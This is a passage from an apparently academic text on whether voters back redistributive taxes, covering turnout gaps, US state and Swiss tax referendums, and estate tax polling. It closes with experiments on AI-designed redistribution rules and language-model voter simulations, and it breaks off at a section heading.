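
The reforms also brought in different kinds of voters. In Austrian surveys, compulsory voting seemed to have a larger effect on people with lower incomes, as the theory requires, but also on people with little interest in politics and no attachment to a party. If such people do not choose a party for its policies, parties have little reason to change those policies. Gianmarco León similarly found that when Peru lowered its fines for not voting, most of those who stopped voting were uninformed, uninterested or politically in the centre. Literacy tests and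 paper ballots, by contrast, had excluded people with a distinct need for schools or clinics.

### Turnout gaps by income

In most rich countries, people with low incomes vote less often than people with high incomes. In 2016 this moved the median US voter to about the 57th percentile of tax filers. A turnout gap of about 20 points would be enough to cause this shift. If 54 percent of the poorer half of a population and 75 percent of the richer half vote, the median voter is at the 57th percentile.

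The median voter model predicts a large effect from closing such a gap. If the person at the 57th percentile earns 80 percent of the average and the person in the middle earns 70 percent, the decisive voter's preferred tax rate would rise from 44 to 55 percent, as in the earlier example. The compulsory voting studies can't test the size of this effect because they measure party support, referendum votes and state spending, not an income tax that the new voters could change. The cross-country link between turnout and redistribution gives the prediction only weak support.

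The effect depends on how a country raises turnout. Ryan Enos, Anthony Fowler and Lynn Vavreck found that campaigns urging people to vote mostly bring out likely voters, which can widen the turnout gap between rich and poor. Bechtel and colleagues cite this finding as the main argument against their own expectation that fines bring out low earners.

Making voting easier can lower taxes. Roland Hodler and co-authors studied Swiss cantons, which introduced postal voting at different dates. As Hoffman and colleagues report, turnout rose, but welfare spending fell by 4 to 7 percent and business taxes by 3 to 7 percent. After the change, voters on average had less education and knew less about politics. Hodler and co-authors argue that candidates could win such voters with advertising paid for by lobbies, and so had less need to offer them benefits. If this is right, a poorer electorate will secure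 more redistribution only when its new members know which candidates propose it.

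## Referendums on progressive taxes in US states and Swiss cantons

A referendum on a tax leaves out the party loyalties that complicate general elections. With only two options, there can be no voting cycle, and each voter can compare their tax bill under the reform with their bill under existing law. The theorem on monotonic reforms applies to this choice, and under it a majority gains from a reform exactly when the median earner does.

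Real referendums still depart from the theory. Rich opponents can pay for a large campaign against a reform. In the theory, the revenue is returned as equal payments, but drafters usually promise it to schools or hospitals, which voters may value more or less than cash. Those who vote are also a self-selected part of the electorate. Turnout in Colorado was 66.68 percent even at the well-attended election of November 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*), and Swiss federal votes usually attract 40 to 55 percent of citizens.

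### Taxes on high incomes in US states

The table gives the share of voters who took the side of the tax, which in Washington's 2024 vote meant voting against its repeal.

| Vote | Tax on high incomes | For the tax | What the median earner stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 2010 | 5% above $200,000, 9% above $500,000 | 36% | A fifth off the state property tax; money for schools and health care |
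| Maine 2016 | 3% surcharge above $200,000 | 51% | Money for schools |
| Illinois 2020 | Graduated rates, up to 7.99%, in place of a flat 4.95% | 47% | An income tax cut of about $45 |
| Arizona 2020 | 3.5% surcharge above $250,000 | 52% | Money for schools and teachers' pay |
| Massachusetts 2022 | 4% surcharge above $1 million | 52% | Money for schools and transport |
| Washington 2024 | Existing 7% tax on capital gains above about $270,000 | 64% | Continued money for schools and child care |

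The median earner would not have paid any of these taxes, so a simple model of self-interest predicts that each would pass by a wide margin. Four of the six passed, three of them narrowly. The two defeats were the only cases in which the median earner would also have received a tax cut.

In both cases, opponents argued that the tax would later be extended beyond the rich. Washington had no income tax in 2010, and its legislature can amend a voter-approved law by simple majority after two years. The Illinois amendment would have let legislators set any graduated rates. Voters who distrust the legislature may therefore see a vote on taxing the rich as a vote on allowing a future tax on everyone.

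Legislatures and courts overturned some surcharges that voters had approved. Maine's legislature repealed its surcharge in 2017. Arizona's courts struck down the state's surcharge before the state had collected it, because the spending it funded would have exceeded a constitutional limit.

Washington's two votes also suggest that it matters which side is seeking change. In 2010, 64 percent voted against creating an income tax, and in 2024, 64 percent voted against repealing a capital gains tax. Unsure people often vote no, which favors the law already in force, known as the reversion point. The comparison is loose, since a capital gains tax is narrower than an income tax and the votes were 14 years apart. Still, the state's history fits the pattern. Washington voters approved an income tax in 1932, but the state supreme court struck it down the next year. Voters then rejected income taxes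 in 10 ballot measures from 1934 to 2010, according to *Voters usually decide one or two income or wealth tax measures* (Gioino 2026). In 2026 legislators enacted a 9.9 percent tax on income above $1 million, so opponents had to persuade voters to repeal it. Voters refused in November, according to *Tax the rich takes off, sort of* (Peck 2026).

California's top income tax rates followed a similar sequence. Voters approved higher rates temporarily in 2012 with 55 percent of the vote, extended them in 2016 with 63 percent, and made them permanent in November 2026. The rates apply to single people earning more than $371,000 and couples earning more than $742,000, according to Bramwell (2026), in *While Billionaire Tax Flounders, Another Progressive Tax in California is Looking Likely*. By 2026, a no vote would have meant a tax cut for high earners and less money for schools.

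### Illinois in 2020 and Colorado in 2026

Illinois and Colorado both voted on replacing a flat income tax with a graduated one that would cut most people's tax, so together they come close to a repeated test of the median earner rule. Colorado's Amendment 87 replaces a flat rate of 4.4 percent with six brackets. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Initiative 195* (2026), an official estimate of the measure's effects, lists them:

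| Taxable income | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| $25,000 to $100,000 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| $100,000 to $500,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| $750,000 to $1 million | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Above $1 million | 4.4% | 8.4% |

Someone with a taxable income of $60,000 saves 0.7 percent of the first $25,000 and 0.2 percent of the next $35,000, or $245 a year. The saving reaches its maximum of $325 at $100,000. Above $500,000 the higher rates reduce the saving, which reaches zero at about $511,000. Someone with a taxable income of $2 million pays about $55,900 more.

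The reform is not monotonic, because the tax change in dollars first falls with income and then rises. But the theorem isn't needed here, because everyone with an income up to $511,000 pays less, and the state gains an estimated $1.98 billion in the 2027–28 budget year, or about $330 per resident, for schools, health care and child care. Woodruff (2026) reports that only about 3 percent of earners pay more.

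The Illinois reform had the same shape with much smaller cuts.

| | Illinois 2020 | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cut at a taxable income of $60,000 | $45 | $245 |
| Income above which the tax would rise | About $252,000 | About $511,000 |
| Use of the new revenue | Mostly the general budget | Schools, health care, child care |
| Who could raise middle earners' rates later | The legislature | Voters |
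| Vote for the leading Democrat on the ballot | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Vote for the reform | 46.7% | 51.4% |

The Colorado share comes from *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (Alvarez 2026), which used the count three days after the election. The amendment passed, and Colorado's secretary of state certified the statewide results on November 27 (Robinson 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*).

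The median earner gained in both states, so the rule correctly predicted the result in Colorado but not in Illinois. The risk of later tax increases could explain both results. Suppose a voter with $60,000 thinks the legislature might later raise the middle rate by half a percentage point, which would cost $300 a year. In Illinois, a 15 percent chance of this would have cancelled the gain of $45. In Colorado the chance would have to be above 80 percent, and the state's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, a constitutional amendment from 1992, requires another public vote before any such increase. A cautious median earner could therefore have voted no in Illinois and yes in Colorado.

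Party loyalty explains the difference about as well. The reform ran about 11 points behind the Democratic candidate for president in Illinois and about 10 points behind the Democratic candidate for governor in Colorado. If a graduated tax generally runs about 10 points behind the Democratic candidate, it passed in Colorado because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. The positions of party leaders complicate this explanation. The governor of Illinois, J. B. Pritzker, spent more than $50 million of his own money to support the reform, while Colorado's governor and governor-elect, both Democrats, opposed the amendment there. Two votes are too few to show which explanation is right.

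Neither explanation accounts for the size of the opposition. In Colorado 48.6 percent voted no. Even if people above the $511,000 threshold had made up 5 percent of voters and all voted no, nearly 44 percent of voters would have opposed a tax cut for themselves. Some of them may have expected to lose in other ways. The new rates apply to companies too, and business groups argued that firms would leave the state.

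Earlier Colorado votes suggest that the threshold matters. In 2018 an amendment that would have raised taxes on income above $150,000 lost with 46 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado voters will decide on a graduated income tax initiative* (2026). In 2025 about 58 percent voted to limit deductions for people with incomes of $300,000 or more and spend the money on school meals, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Proposition MM, Reduce State Income Tax Deductions*. In theory, the higher threshold should hardly affect the median earner's vote, but it matters to people who expect to earn more one day and to comfortable households that vote in large numbers.

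The legal threshold for passing was in doubt. Ballotpedia wrote before the election that Amendment 87 would need 55 percent, and Focal News' *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election* (2026) reports that another amendment on the same ballot failed with 51.15 percent because it fell short of that threshold. A simple majority was enough for Amendment 87, probably because it removed the requirement of a single rate, and Colorado exempts amendments that only repeal part of its constitution from the 55 percent rule.

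Opponents also put a rival law on the ballot that would have capped the income tax rate at 4.4 percent. Voters answered yes or no to each measure rather than choosing between them, so both could have passed. In that case, the one with more yes votes would have prevailed wherever they conflicted. The cap failed, so this rule was not needed.

### Billionaires' wealth in California

Californians kept their high income tax rates but rejected Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth to fund health care, food assistance and education. The state had 186 billionaires in a 2023 count. The tax would have applied to people who lived in California at the start of 2026, so billionaires could not have avoided it by moving away before the vote. Almost every voter who considered only this one payment could therefore have expected to gain, and had a very strong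 reason to vote yes.

The proposition had 45 percent of the vote with 60 percent of ballots counted, according to *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters* (Rainey, 2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $100 million of the $300 million that went to the campaign against it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours such taxes, argues in *Colorado, Washington, and California Voters Raise, Protect Funding for Critical Public Services* that the donors' money contributed to the defeat.

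Opposition spending may have hurt Proposition 40, but Washington's 2010 income tax did worse with far smaller gifts from opponents. Gioino reports that Jeff Bezos and the former Microsoft chief Steve Ballmer each gave $100,000 to oppose it, while Bill Gates Sr. gave $500,000 in support. In Illinois, the investor Ken Griffin's spending against the graduated tax roughly matched Pritzker's in favour. Donors also spend most when they fear losing, so comparing spending with results gives little evidence of what the money achieved. California's governor, a Democrat, also opposed Proposition 40, and some voters may have believed that other rich people would leave for fear of a second tax.

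Billionaires also backed Propositions 41 and 42, which were meant to block Proposition 40, and reports on their results differ. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wrote the day after the vote that an amendment making future wealth taxes very hard to enact would probably pass. More than three weeks later, Peck reported that voters had rejected a measure prohibiting taxes on accumulated wealth. The reports may concern different propositions, or the late count may have changed the result. Proposition 40 failed, but it is uncertain how free California remains to try again.

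Voters elsewhere moved in the other direction. North Carolina halved its constitutional cap on income tax rates, to 3.5 percent, and Iowa made income taxes harder to raise. In August, though, 83 percent of Missouri voters had rejected a plan to phase out the state income tax. Nationally, voters approved 20 of the 40 statewide measures on income or wealth taxes between 2000 and 2025. These totals partly reflect who drafts the questions, because activists and unions drafted most of the proposals to tax the rich and choose states where they expect to win.

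### Obwalden's falling rates

Swiss voters have sometimes approved regressive taxes. Obwalden, a small canton in central Switzerland with fairly high taxes, wanted to attract wealthy residents. In December 2005 about 86 percent of its voters accepted a tax law under which the average rate fell as income rose above 300,000 francs. The canton of Schaffhausen already had rates that fell at the highest incomes.

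A median earner can favour such a tax if rich people move easily, as in the earlier example of top earners who might go abroad. In a small canton, top earners' taxable income can be so elastic that the revenue-maximizing top rate is very low. Other cantons, whose citizens had no vote in Obwalden, lose the taxpayers it gains.

Some residents challenged the law, and in June 2007 the Federal Supreme Court struck it down for violating the ability-to-pay principle. The court rejected competition between cantons as a justification. That December, about nine in ten Obwalden voters approved a flat rate with an exemption instead, which meets the court's test because the average rate never falls as income rises.

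Voters in Uri adopted a flat tax in 2008, and voters in neighbouring Schwyz, a low-tax canton, rejected one in 2016. A flat tax can raise taxes on middle earners while cutting them at the top, so a self-interested middle earner has to consider the exemption as well as the rate.

### Swiss federal votes on high incomes and inheritance

Swiss citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. To pass, the amendment needs a majority of both voters and cantons. Left-wing parties have used this process several times to propose taxes on the rich.

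| Vote | Proposal | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | A minimum cantonal and local rate of 22% on income above 250,000 francs, and a minimum wealth tax | 42% |
| June 2015 | A 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs, mainly for pensions | 29% |
| September 2021 (the "99%" initiative) | Counting capital income above a threshold at 150% of its value, to pay for tax cuts or benefits for people on low and middle incomes | 35% |
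| November 2025 | A 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, for climate policy | 22% |

The 99% initiative was named for the share of people its sponsors expected to gain, but nearly two thirds of voters rejected it. The 2025 tax would have affected roughly 2,500 people and received the least support of all. Broadly, support was lower when fewer people would have paid, the opposite of what one would predict by counting winners and losers.

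Opponents in 2025 argued that the people subject to the tax would leave, and that the income and wealth taxes they already paid would be lost. The economist Marius Brülhart estimated for the federal government that most of the tax base could disappear through emigration and tax planning. If voters believed this, voting no was in their own interest. The planned use of the revenue may also have mattered, since a voter who wanted to tax large fortunes might not have wanted to spend the money on climate policy.

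Voters' beliefs about mobility can also be wrong. Most cantons have cut or abolished inheritance taxes for children since the 1970s, and politicians argued that rich pensioners would otherwise move to cantons with lower taxes. Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet compared cantons over time and found that wealthy people of retirement age hardly responded to the tax. This finding does not settle the 2025 argument, because a 50 percent tax on very large fortunes could drive away more people than the low cantonal rates did. But it does mean that a majority can vote down a tax because of an assumed elasticity that nobody has measured.

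### Direct democracy across cantons

Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote, and some must hold one on any large item of spending. Lars Feld, Justina Fischer and Gebhard Kirchgässner compared cantons over the 1980s and 1990s and found that those with more direct democracy spent less on redistribution and redistributed less. But when they controlled for inequality before tax, inequality after tax was no higher in those cantons. They suggest that cantons with direct democracy may redistribute more efficiently.

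Cantons with strong referendum rights are mostly German-speaking, and their citizens may want smaller government anyway. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann dealt with this by following each canton from 1890 to 2000 as its own rules changed. A compulsory referendum on spending lowered cantonal spending by about 12 percent, less than in earlier comparisons between cantons. They measured the size of the budget, and a smaller budget can be more or less progressive.

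### Votes by neighbourhood and by person

Statewide totals don't show who voted which way, so Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington (2011) used California's results for small areas to see whether people vote for less redistribution when their own prospects improve. They looked at which industries each area's residents worked in and how those industries were doing more widely. If aerospace companies are laying people off while software companies are hiring, an area full of aerospace engineers suffers for reasons unrelated to its politics. Comparing rich and poor areas would not be enough, because their residents differ in many ways besides income.

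Areas whose job prospects improved became less likely to support redistributive measures, as self-interest predicts. Their votes on other measures moved in the same direction, but by less, which Brunner and colleagues interpret as people keeping their opinions consistent. The shocks also affected turnout, but Brunner and colleagues argue that most of the result comes from changes in opinion rather than in who voted. This is the best evidence from actual ballots that economic interest changes votes on redistribution. But it concerns changes at the margin, and many people could still be voting against their own interest all the time.

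To see what else influences individual votes, Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr and Julien Senn had a broadly representative sample of Swiss people divide real money between themselves and a stranger, at varying cost to themselves, and asked how they had voted in national referendums on redistribution. About half the participants disliked inequality, about a third were altruistic, giving mainly to help the other person, and a small minority were mostly selfish. The first two groups supported redistribution more than the selfish did, and the difference was concentrated among better-off people, who have something to lose. In the Innsbruck experiment, too, fair-minded voters appeared mainly among the rich.

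Epper and colleagues also found that believing everybody has a fair chance in life reduced support for redistribution only among people who cared about others. A selfish low earner wants the money whatever the cause of inequality, but a fair-minded one may vote no if they think the rich have earned their wealth. Concern for fairness can therefore lead people to vote against taxing the rich as well as for it, which helps explain why a population with so few selfish people rejected the 99% initiative by such a wide margin. The study relies on the votes people remembered or chose to report, and someone who gives money away in front of a researcher may also prefer to report a generous vote.

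## Surveys on estate tax repeal and tax cuts for the few

Majorities in several of these referendums rejected taxes that few of them would ever have paid. The results don't show whether these voters knew this, but surveys can measure both what people think a tax does and whether they want it. The most studied case is the US estate tax, a federal tax on wealth left at death. It applies only above an exemption, and in the early 2000s about 2 percent of people who died left enough to owe it. Yet most Americans told pollsters they wanted to abolish it. More Americans also supported than opposed President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which mainly benefited the rich.

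A government that listens mostly to affluent people could pass such laws against the majority's wishes. But the majority seemed to support these laws, which is harder to explain with a model of self-interested voters.

### Poll results and question wording

The political scientist Larry Bartels collected the main polls in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (Bartels, 2003). His own analysis uses the 2002 National Election Study, an academic survey that interviewed 1,511 people before that year's midterm election and 1,346 of them again afterwards.

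| Survey | Proposal | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Election Study, 2002 | "Doing away with" the estate tax | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| NPR, Kaiser Foundation and Kennedy School, 2003 | Eliminating the "estate tax" | 54% | 16% | 29% |
| Same survey, other half of respondents | Eliminating what "some people call the death tax" | 60% | 15% | 26% |
| CBS News, April 2001 | Bush's $1.6 trillion tax cut plan | 51% | 37% | 12% |
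| National Election Study, 2002 | The "big tax cut" of 2001 | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Harris, June 2003 | The 2003 tax cut | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Calling the estate tax the "death tax", the name its opponents promoted, raised support for repeal by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Giving people an easy way to say that they had no view mattered more. Of those interviewed in 2002, 41 percent had not thought about the 2001 tax cut or had no answer, so although the cut had far more supporters than opponents, its supporters were not a majority.

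Citizens for Tax Justice, an advocacy group, estimated that the 2001 law would save households in the richest 1 percent an average of $342,000 over ten years, and those in the poorest 60 percent about $3,300. In the CBS poll, 55 percent thought that rich people would benefit most from the plan.

The estate tax has since become even narrower. The exemption was $1 million in 2003, and by 2011 only the largest 0.1 percent of estates paid it. The 2025 tax law set the exemption at $15 million per person from 2026, rising with inflation.

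### Mistaken self-interest

Bartels found that most people who worried about inequality favoured repealing the estate tax. Among those who thought the income gap had grown and that this was bad, 66 percent favoured repeal, as did 68 percent of those who thought the rich paid too little income tax. The figure was also 66 percent among the 11 percent of respondents who held both these views, had family incomes below $50,000, wanted more government spending and blamed government policy for inequality. In the published version of the article, Bartels (2005) concludes that people "largely failed to connect inequality and public policy".

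People's views of their own taxes predicted their answers much better. Those who thought they paid too much income tax were more likely to want the estate tax abolished, even after Bartels controlled for party, ideology and income. This view accounted for about a third of the margin by which supporters of repeal outnumbered opponents. The effect was about 70 percent larger among people with low and middle incomes than among the top third, who were more likely to gain from repeal.

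Many of these people may have thought the tax applied to them. In the NPR survey, 49 percent said most families have to pay estate tax, and 33 percent said few do. Of those who favoured repeal, 69 percent said one reason was that the tax might affect them someday.

Slemrod (2003), in *The Role of Misconceptions in Support for Regressive Tax Reform*, measured how much the mistaken belief that most families pay the estate tax affects support for repeal. Among people with an opinion, 82 percent favoured abolishing the tax, and holding this belief made a person about 10 percentage points more likely to do so. If half the public holds it, correcting everyone would lower support by only about 5 points.

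Misinformation could matter more for other taxes. In the same survey, 53 percent of people with an opinion wanted to replace the income tax with a flat-rate tax, and 41 percent of all respondents thought that high earners would then pay more. About half believed that middle-income families already paid a larger share of their income in tax than high-income families, but according to the Congressional Budget Office, the top 1 percent paid 24 percent of their income in federal income tax in 2000 and the middle fifth paid 5 percent. Slemrod estimates that correcting the mistake about high earners would reduce support for a flat-rate tax from 53 to about 43 percent.

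These estimates compare people who hold different beliefs, so they don't prove that the beliefs cause the opinions. Someone who dislikes the estate tax may guess that it hits most families. Surveys also give people little reason to think carefully. In an experiment described in *Public Ignorance and Estate Tax Repeal* (Krupnikov, Levine and colleagues, 2006), 36 percent of respondents knew that fewer than 5 percent of Americans leave enough to owe estate tax, compared with 47 percent of those offered $1 for a correct answer. Some of the apparent ignorance was therefore lack of effort, but a small majority of those offered money still got the answer wrong.

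### The dispute over "simple ignorance"

Bartels made a stronger claim about the 2001 tax cut, attributing the public's support for it entirely to "simple ignorance". He used interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person was about politics. On a scale from −1 (strongly opposed) to +1 (strongly in favour), he estimated average support at 0.84 among the least informed and −0.06 among the best informed.

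Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, objected that this calculation assumed that information affects everyone in the same way. They separated the parties and found that it does not:

| Information rating | Democrats supporting the tax cut | Republicans supporting the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average or below | 54% | 89% |
| Fairly high | 39% | 91% |
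| Very high | 35% | 96% |

Almost all well-informed Republicans supported the tax cut, so ignorance can't explain their view. Lupia and colleagues also point out that people had other reasons to favour a cut, since the economy was slowing, the federal surplus was larger than expected, and economists of both parties had endorsed some kind of cut.

In a reply, *Homer Gets a Warm Hug*, Bartels (2007) argued that both analyses imply that a fully informed public would have been "lukewarm, at best". Lupia and colleagues' estimates support this. Combined across the two parties, they show average support falling from about 0.85 among the least informed to about 0.15 among the best informed. The word "entirely" was too strong, but on these estimates the wide margin of support depended on Democrats who knew little about politics.

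Both sets of estimates rely on a statistical correction. Two interviewers who rated the same person often disagreed, and the method allows for this by enlarging the estimated effect of information. In the uncorrected data, support for the cut falls only from 70 percent among people rated average or below to 67 percent among those rated very high. The conclusion that better information would have made the public lukewarm therefore depends on the correction.

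Krupnikov and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that attentive people learn where their party stands and tend to follow it. An informed Democrat may have opposed the tax cut because Democratic leaders did, without knowing who gained from it. An experiment in the 2002 survey suggests that such cues matter. When interviewers said that "Congress passed" the tax cut, people who thought their own taxes were too high were much more likely to support it than others. When interviewers said that "President Bush signed" it, this difference was about a quarter as large.

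Ignorance explains support for estate tax repeal less well than it explains support for the 2001 tax cut. Krupnikov and colleagues found that Democrats who knew that few families pay the estate tax were 27 percentage points less likely to favour repeal than Democrats who did not know this. Among Republicans the difference was 7 points. Even among people who knew how few families pay, about half of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans wanted the tax abolished.

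### Campaigns and the design of the tax cuts

Other researchers put more of the responsibility on politicians and campaigners. Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro's 2005 book describes how business owners, farmers and wealthy families built a coalition for repeal during the 1990s. By 2000 repeal had support in both parties. Krupnikov and colleagues cite Graetz and Shapiro's later work with Mayling Birney, which reports that 65 House Democrats and 9 Senate Democrats voted for repeal that year. But Krupnikov and colleagues also cite Bartels's finding that the public had opposed inheritance taxes for decades before the campaign began. The campaign may therefore have done more to turn an existing dislike into a bill than to create the dislike.

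Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2005 that the Bush tax cuts did not match voters' priorities, and that Republican leaders passed them by controlling the agenda and the design of the laws. The timing of the 2001 cuts fits this argument, since most of the cuts for ordinary households took effect immediately and most of those for the very rich came later. According to Citizens for Tax Justice, the top 1 percent's share of the benefits was due to rise from 7 percent in 2001 to 52 percent in 2010. A voter who judged the law by its first year would have seen a fairly broad tax cut.

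Poll results also depended on the options offered. When the pollster Mark Penn offered three choices on the estate tax in 2001, only 23 percent wanted to eliminate it, 16 percent wanted to leave it alone, and 56 percent wanted to exempt small family farms and businesses "but not multimillionaires". A yes-or-no question about repeal leaves out the most popular of these options, just as an agenda setter can by allowing a vote on only one proposal.

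### Objections on principle

Some people think any tax on inheritances is wrong, whoever pays it. In the NPR survey, 92 percent of those who favoured repeal agreed that the money "was already taxed once". But it is easy to agree with a reason that an interviewer reads out, and large majorities agreed with each of the four reasons on the list.

A better test is whether people still want repeal when the tax applies only to the very rich. The NPR survey tried this by raising the exemption in steps:

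| Preferred policy | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Keep the tax as it is | 15% |
| Keep it for estates of $1 million or more | 26% |
| Keep it for estates of $5 million or more | 11% |
| Keep it for estates of $25 million or more | 7% |
| Eliminate it even for estates of $25 million or more | 26% |
| Don't know or refused | 15% |

About a quarter of the public opposed the tax at any level, less than half the share that had favoured repeal. The exemption was already $1 million, so many of the people in the second row accepted the existing tax once they were told whom it covered.

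### Information experiments

In a survey experiment, a computer chooses at random who receives information, so informed and uninformed people should not differ systematically in other ways. John Sides found in 2011 that telling people how few estates pay the tax greatly reduced support for repeal. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger test on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. One group of about 2,000 people answered questions about policy straight away. A second group first looked up their place in the US income distribution and saw what they would earn if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. They also saw that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and that only the largest 0.1 percent of estates pay estate tax.

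| Outcome | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a "very serious problem" | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the top 1 percent | 30% | +0.9 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Trust the government | 16% | −3 points |

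Support for raising the estate tax tripled, an increase about twice the gap between liberals and conservatives on the question. Support for other policies barely changed, although the same people had become more worried about inequality.

The estate tax result held up a month later, when Kuziemko and colleagues surveyed the participants again. The information raised the share who said they would send their senator a petition for a higher estate tax by only 6 points, from 23 percent. The participants were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, but weighting the answers to match a national poll hardly changed the results. The original text combined information with persuasion, arguing that the tax helps social mobility. A version with only the facts had a smaller effect, raising support by about half.

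One reason support for the other policies changed so little is distrust of government. Nearly nine in ten participants agreed that politicians work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. In a follow-up experiment, asking people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered their trust in government and their support for nearly all programmes to reduce poverty.

Bartels's explanation also found some support. Making people think about life at the poverty line increased their concern about poverty but hardly changed the policies they wanted. When Kuziemko and colleagues also told people how much food stamps and the minimum wage help such families, support for the minimum wage and most anti-poverty programmes rose. People seem to need to see how a particular policy affects the problem they care about, and learning who pays the estate tax shows them this directly.

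Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martín Tetaz told people in Argentina where their household stood in the income distribution. Most poor participants had thought they were better off than they were, and they became more supportive of policies to reduce poverty once they knew. Correcting people's mistakes about their own position can therefore change their views on more than the estate tax.

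### Voters who misjudge their own gains

The median voter in Meltzer and Richard's model knows how much they will pay in tax and how much they will get back. Suppose an estate tax pays for services worth 500 to each of five voters, and only the richest voter's family will ever owe it. If everyone knows this, the tax survives by four votes to one. But if two of the other four mistakenly think their families have a one-in-ten chance of owing 10,000, they expect to lose 1,000 and gain 500. They vote with the richest voter, and repeal wins by three votes to two.

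When hardly anyone owes a tax, voters who are wrong about whether they owe it nearly all believe that they do, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Taxes on the very rich are especially prone to this error, though it can hardly explain why Swiss voters rejected a tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

Voters also have little reason to correct their mistakes. Lupia and colleagues note that citizens choose among a few candidates, not among tax policies, so time spent studying a tax rarely changes anything. The 2002 survey asked some people about the tax cut, a possible war with Iraq, corporate scandals and the election campaign, and more than 98 percent of them had thought about at least one of the four.

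Voting can produce a stable result even when voters are mistaken, because the median voter theorem depends on what people want and not on why they want it. However, economists use income to predict which tax each person wants, and income was a poor predictor of support for estate tax repeal. Single crossing would lead us to expect more support among richer people, but family income had almost no effect in Bartels's analysis or in Slemrod's.

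## Letting voters set the objective of an AI tax designer

Many people in these surveys misjudged who pays a tax, and some changed their minds once they learned who does. Voters could instead be asked what they want taxes to achieve, and an AI tax designer could work out the schedule. The direct evidence on combining votes with AI tax designers comes from an experiment with human players and from simulations in which language models play the voters.

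### An AI trained to win votes

In an early experiment, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game for money. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Players kept some coins and paid the rest into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use for a few more rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

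An AI designed one of the two rules. The researchers first trained neural networks on thousands of earlier games to imitate human players. They assumed that these simulated players would vote for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with, because this had predicted people's votes in pilot games. They then trained a program to divide the fund so that it won the most simulated votes.

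The table shows the three standard rules that the AI's rule competed against. The payouts are for a round in which the richest player pays in 5 of their 10 coins and each of the others pays in both of their 2 coins, so the fund grows to 17.6 coins.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Richest player receives | Each other player receives | Vote for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
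| Libertarian | In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It also won 63.3 percent of the vote against people the researchers had trained for up to an hour and paid £2 per vote won.

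Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when the players were very unequal. It won 64.5 percent of the vote when everyone started with 10 coins, but only 43.5 percent when one player started with 10 and the other three with 2. Its 47.4 percent share in the two most unequal versions combined was not reliably different from half. Simulations had predicted about 52 percent with equal coins and 51 percent with the most unequal ones, underestimating the effect of inequality.

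Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players who maximized only their own earnings. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and the version lost the vote to the original by 57.2 to 42.8 percent. A designer trained to win a majority's votes therefore still needs accurate predictions of how the minority will respond.

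The experiment shows that training on votes can produce a popular rule in a small game. It is weaker evidence about income taxes, because the players chose how much to contribute and had tried both rules before voting. They also voted on two finished rules, not on the AI's objective, which the researchers had set as winning votes.

### Elections among simulated workers

In Karten and colleagues' simulated economy, workers elected a planner each year to set the tax schedule. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about a quarter less wellbeing. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and total wellbeing rose or drifted depending on who won.

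One would expect such frequent turnover if no schedule could beat all the others, but Karten and colleagues did not test whether this was so. The turnover could also come from inconsistent voting, since all the workers ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was small even in 2025.

Work from 2026 gives further reason for caution about simulated voters. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town of 100 language-model agents and found that replacing the underlying model changed every outcome they measured. They also gave 20 agents a cash grant, of which the agents spent only 3 to 4 percent, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. A designer that learned from such agents could badly misjudge how people would respond to a larger payment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*,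 also from 2026, goes further into politics by having agents elect a manager every five rounds after campaign speeches and private deals.

None of these studies let people vote on the objective itself. The next sections therefore use the theory and evidence on ordinary tax votes to infer how five ways of giving voters control might work.

### A vote on one number

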